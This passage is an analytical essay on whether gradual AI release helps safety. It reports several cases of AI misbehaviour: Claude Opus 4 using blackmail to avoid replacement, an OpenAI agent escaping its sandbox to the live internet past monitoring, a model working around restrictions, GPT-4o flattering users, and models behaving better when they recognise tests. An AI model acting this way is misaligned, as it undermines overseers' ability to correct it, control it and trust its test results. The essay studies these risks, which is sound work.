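AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last "a lot longer". The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them extra access at the start. A well-guarded company would be harder to break into. But the models went from breaking into a weak network to breaking into a hardened one in less than eight months, and many organisations couldn't replace an old computer system in that time.

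Some institutions did adapt. In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues cited the failure of AISI, the British institute, to get access to frontier models before their release. In November 2026 AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its launch, with safeguards off. The same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. But AISI published its results about two weeks after the launch, and hospitals need money and staff to follow such advice.

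Anthropic tried to create a buffer. In April it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. In November it offered the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

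A restricted release gives defenders a head start, but it depends on safeguards that criminals can't get round and on other developers not releasing something similar without any. Once defenders find a flaw, every organisation that uses the software still has to install the repair. Defenders do best where a few companies can update millions of machines automatically, and worst with old industrial equipment that operators can't easily switch off, where a head start of a few months may change very little.

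### Models kept inside the labs

If a lab uses its strongest model only internally, the rest of society adapts to a weaker one. The gap depends on the length of the delay and the speed of progress. At METR's rate, a model three months ahead can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the public model can. If progress were twice as fast, the ratio would be about 3.2, so a fixed release schedule wouldn't keep the increases in capability between releases small.

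Progress may also be doubling in speed. Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already met that threshold, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is less sure that it will compound, and wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that full automation of AI research now looked much closer, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress afterward.

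Defenders of gradual release can answer that secrecy is a reason for labs to disclose more, since a lab can tell people what a model does without selling it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest reporting large training runs, publishing safety test results before release, and sharing incident records. The METR investigation was a disclosure of this kind, and the public learned something from it about research at Anthropic that they could not have learned by using Claude.

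In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR explained that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that might speed up other developers. That concern is fair, since a race would leave everyone less time to adapt, but the removals prevent outsiders from checking much of the reasoning. For most purposes, outsiders don't need the training details. A bank preparing for better hackers needs to know what the next model can do and when others are likely to have it, and a lab can usually reveal that much without explaining how it trained the model.

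### Safe Superintelligence and the straight shot

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. The company described itself as a "straight-shot" lab with superintelligence as its only product. Selling nothing else was supposed to protect its safety work from commercial pressure, and it would also give competitors fewer products to try to match.

By November 2025 Sutskever had come to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw the attraction of staying out of the market, but that the plan might change if superintelligence took a long time to build, or because there was a lot of value in people seeing the most powerful AI at work. He argued that people find very powerful AI hard to imagine, and that reading an essay about it isn't like watching it do something. He expected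 governments and the public to want to act, and rival companies to become more careful, as AI became more visibly powerful. He added that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release.

A company that began gradual releases only at the end of development would leave the public a great deal to absorb. If it worked in private for two years while capability grew at METR's rate, its first product could handle tasks about a hundred times as long as anything it might have released at the start. Other companies' products would have prepared people for part of that jump, so a single lab can skip intermediate releases while relying on the rest of the industry to prepare the public. If every lab did the same, nobody outside the labs would see the intermediate models.

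## Do lessons from released systems carry over to superhuman ones?

Intermediate models also give safety researchers something to study. Christiano emphasized this in 2023 when defending his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Developers used RLHF to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, and some safety researchers thought this commercial boost did more harm than the research did good.

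Christiano valued work close to the danger so highly because researchers could watch nearly dangerous systems fail in the ways that matter, such as cheating to get a high score or behaving well only to avoid correction. He also thought most fields advance by solving real problems one at a time. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if someone did it. Once a working version existed, people could observe its flaws and try to fix them.

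In 2023, Nora Belrose, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, drew a similar lesson from history. Before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose judged that this work had achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. To correct a system, researchers have to see what it is doing, choose a remedy and apply it, and a pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose also shared the hope that each generation of models would help align the next.

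Researchers during a pause would keep the latest models, unlike researchers before 2020, who had no capable ones. Nate Soares of MIRI told Altman, in comments on a draft of the 2023 essay, that if capabilities stopped advancing, researchers would have many years of alignment work to catch up on, much of it in understanding what happens inside models. A pause would still stop researchers from observing the failures Christiano most wanted to study, which appear only in stronger systems.

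### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks that experience with weaker systems leaves out the most important case, an AI that could win a fight with its overseers. An AI that would lose has good reason to cooperate, whatever it wants. One that shares human goals and one that is waiting until it can win would therefore both behave well at first, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about what either will do once it can win.

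In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compared making superhuman AI safe to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but it has to work in space, where nobody can repair it. Similarly, developers can test an AI only while they can still correct it, but it has to stay safe once they no longer can.

Soares had told Altman directly that continuously deploying weak systems wouldn't help with the one-shot problems he expected, and that the policy looked like a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of advancing capabilities. He later added that these problems required much more than releasing weak systems, and that no leading company seemed on track to find what else was needed. He still recommended learning from existing models by studying their internals, while keeping private any findings that might speed up AI progress. He thought Altman had reworded parts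 of the essay to allow for more points of view without engaging much with the main disagreements.

Christiano accepts that people may have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant that researchers can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can build small-scale examples of alignment failures and test remedies on them, much as engineers test a space probe in a vacuum chamber.

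Christiano thinks the greater difficulty is institutional. A rocket that explodes on the launch pad forces its builders to stop, but an AI with a serious hidden flaw may sell very well. So developers could build AGI without solving the problem, even if they could run the experiments needed to solve it.

He also doubts that there will be a single critical try, since people might hand over responsibility to AI gradually. One proposal for doing this would limit how far each new model's behaviour can differ from that of a model known to be safe. Researchers can measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(*p*/*q*) over the new model's actions, where *p* is the probability that the new model takes an action and *q* is the probability that the safe model would have taken it.

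A critic replied that such a limit might protect against random errors but not against an AI searching for a way round it, because even a small part of a model's behaviour can be dangerous. Suppose a new model matches the old one except in one situation in a million, where it always does something the old model would have done one time in a thousand. The divergence in that situation is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, but the average over all situations is only about 0.0000069, which would pass almost any limit.

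Lessons can also fail to carry over because the technology changes. In 2022 one researcher expected dangerous AI to come from goal-directed systems built very differently from language models. He or she thought the danger might arrive within a couple of years of those systems becoming prominent, in which case people would have learned little about them from chatbots. Someone replied that developers would turn language models into agents by improving their step-by-step reasoning. That has since happened, so much of what researchers learned about language models still applies to the leading agents. But the systems have also changed in the way the first researcher worried about, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train them to pursue goals over long periods.

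### Faults that trial and error misses

Trial and error can fail even when a system isn't plotting anything. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) starts from the premise that if people can make AI safe by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong, they probably will. It concludes that most of the danger lies in worlds where that process breaks down, and that safety researchers should concentrate on those.

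Training can break the process by hiding faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. They fix some errors but also stop the program from reporting others. The number of messages falls, but the product gets worse for customers. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect, because it rewards a model for whatever its human raters fail to notice. This could happen even with a fairly weak model.

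People may also not know which dangers to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, test it thoroughly and share the plans, without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run smoothly, and a short trial would have missed its harm, which became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale.

Finally, trial and error improves only what people can measure. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, a campaigner can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but can't find out in the same way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them.

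Christiano replies that researchers can make hidden faults easier to study by training comparison models without RLHF, and by deliberately giving a model a weak overseer and then having a stronger one check what the weak one missed. But this requires an overseer who can recognise the right answer, and for a superhuman model there may not be one.

Belrose is more optimistic. The standard training algorithm calculates how changing every parameter in a neural network would affect the model's score, and it tends to favour simple solutions, so Belrose expects it to remove a secret plan that does nothing to improve the score. But training does not directly penalise a tendency that never affects the score. Experiments are needed to tell whether the preference for simplicity is strong enough to remove such a tendency.

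Another critic objected that iteration can work to varying degrees, so Wentworth was wrong to divide worlds sharply into those where it works and those where it fails. The critic argued that a technique that fixes some problems and hides others might still do enough good to prevent catastrophe. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the faults customers notice without help from safety researchers, and that worlds in which a little more of that work would save humanity are very rare. He put the probability that iteration fails to align AGI close to 1. The critic pointed out that Christiano, whose example Wentworth had used, was far less pessimistic. Wentworth's examples show how iteration can fail, but they don't establish how often it will.

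A commenter suggested counting the attempts available to make AI safe before an irreversible catastrophe. On this view, gradual progress helps without guaranteeing success, because it allows several attempts where a sudden takeoff might allow none. However, competition limits the time for these attempts, and the problem changes as AI improves.

*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) defends experimentation by arguing that long chains of reasoning go wrong without evidence to correct them. For example, if each of 20 independent steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. This counts equally against both detailed plans for safe superintelligence and long arguments that disaster is certain.

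In October 2025, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* asked whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that always does. The essay is fairly sympathetic to this approach, but it still argues that trying to build a correctable superintelligence is reckless and predicts that the attempt would fail.

### What public release can teach

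OpenAI learned from releasing a model that it had been measuring the wrong thing. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

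The update did well in OpenAI's tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on April 25, saw over the weekend that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on April 28. It then promised to test for flattery before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

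Trial and error worked here, in that OpenAI found the fault within days and could undo the update. But the company didn't need hundreds of millions of users to discover that the model flattered people. Its staff had already discussed the risk, and a suitable test or more attention to the expert testers might have been enough. OpenAI learned more from the release about its users than about the model, because it hadn't fully recognised how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that was much less common a year earlier.

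Public use also exposes rare faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users. A fault that affects one user in a million each week would reach about 500 of them, whereas a private trial with 5,000 people would produce one case roughly every four years. Release is a good way to find such faults when they are tolerable, but a very bad way to find one that could kill many people the first time it happens.

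A lab can learn a lot without releasing anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and it worked around restrictions in ways that existing tests hadn't revealed. The company suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately.

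OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor and restored limited access. It called this a success for iterative deployment, but nobody outside the company had been using the model. The episode supports trying out a system in small steps, which a developer can do before any public launch.

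### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

Two months after OpenAI published that account, an important safeguard failed with another unreleased model. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had assumed in its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, that the model couldn't get online and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

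OpenAI stopped the run and, by September 25, had paused other training and testing of its most capable models. This was its second halt in three months, and the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October that training had restarted without internet access.

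The incident supports the case for learning from failures, since it was mild enough for OpenAI to stop the run and strengthen its controls. It also supports Soares's worry. OpenAI had recently improved its monitoring in response to other failures, but it learned that the monitoring was unsound only when a model got past it, which would be too late with a system able to defeat its overseers.

A more gradual public release would have made no difference, as with the hacking incident that summer. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. In November its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company also doubts that it can make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, citing the "emergent complexity"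 that comes with each new level of capability. If new complexity does emerge at each level, evidence from one generation supports only limited conclusions about the next.

### Models that recognise tests

The arguments for gradual release and for private testing both rely on predicting a model's behaviour from its past behaviour. This is harder if the model can tell when someone is testing it. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional scenario in which blackmail could save it from replacement. The model used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably a test. The comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test reduced blackmail, since the runs may have differed in other ways.

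A later experiment came closer to showing that models behave better because they recognize tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that special training had cut the rate of secret rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers changed its written reasoning to make it less aware of the test, it broke rules more often. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing tests more often.

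By February 2026, models' awareness of being tested had become a practical obstacle to evaluating them. In preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work.

Passing safety tests is weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise the tests. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it mistakes for real use and in none of those it recognises. If it recognises no tests, the chance that it passes 100 in a row is about 1 in 5 billion, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of safety. If it recognises 95% of them, it misbehaves in only 1% of tests and has a 37% chance of passing all 100. Someone who initially put the chance of misalignment at 10% should then lower it only to about 4%. If it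 recognises every test, a clean record provides no evidence of safety.

Safety researchers disagree about whether gradual deployment would reveal misalignment before it becomes catastrophic. Some expect misaligned models to cause visible harm in ordinary use long before they could take over. Others expect observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train away whatever they notice. That would look like progress even if the models were still misaligned. Companies may also tolerate more misbehaviour from a model as it becomes more useful.

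The incidents of 2026 favour the first group so far. Real use also avoids part of the problem, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will eventually fail to detect one and misbehave. But real use won't expose a model that behaves well until it can misbehave successfully. Detecting such a model would require evidence from its internals about its goals, which developers can look for without releasing it.
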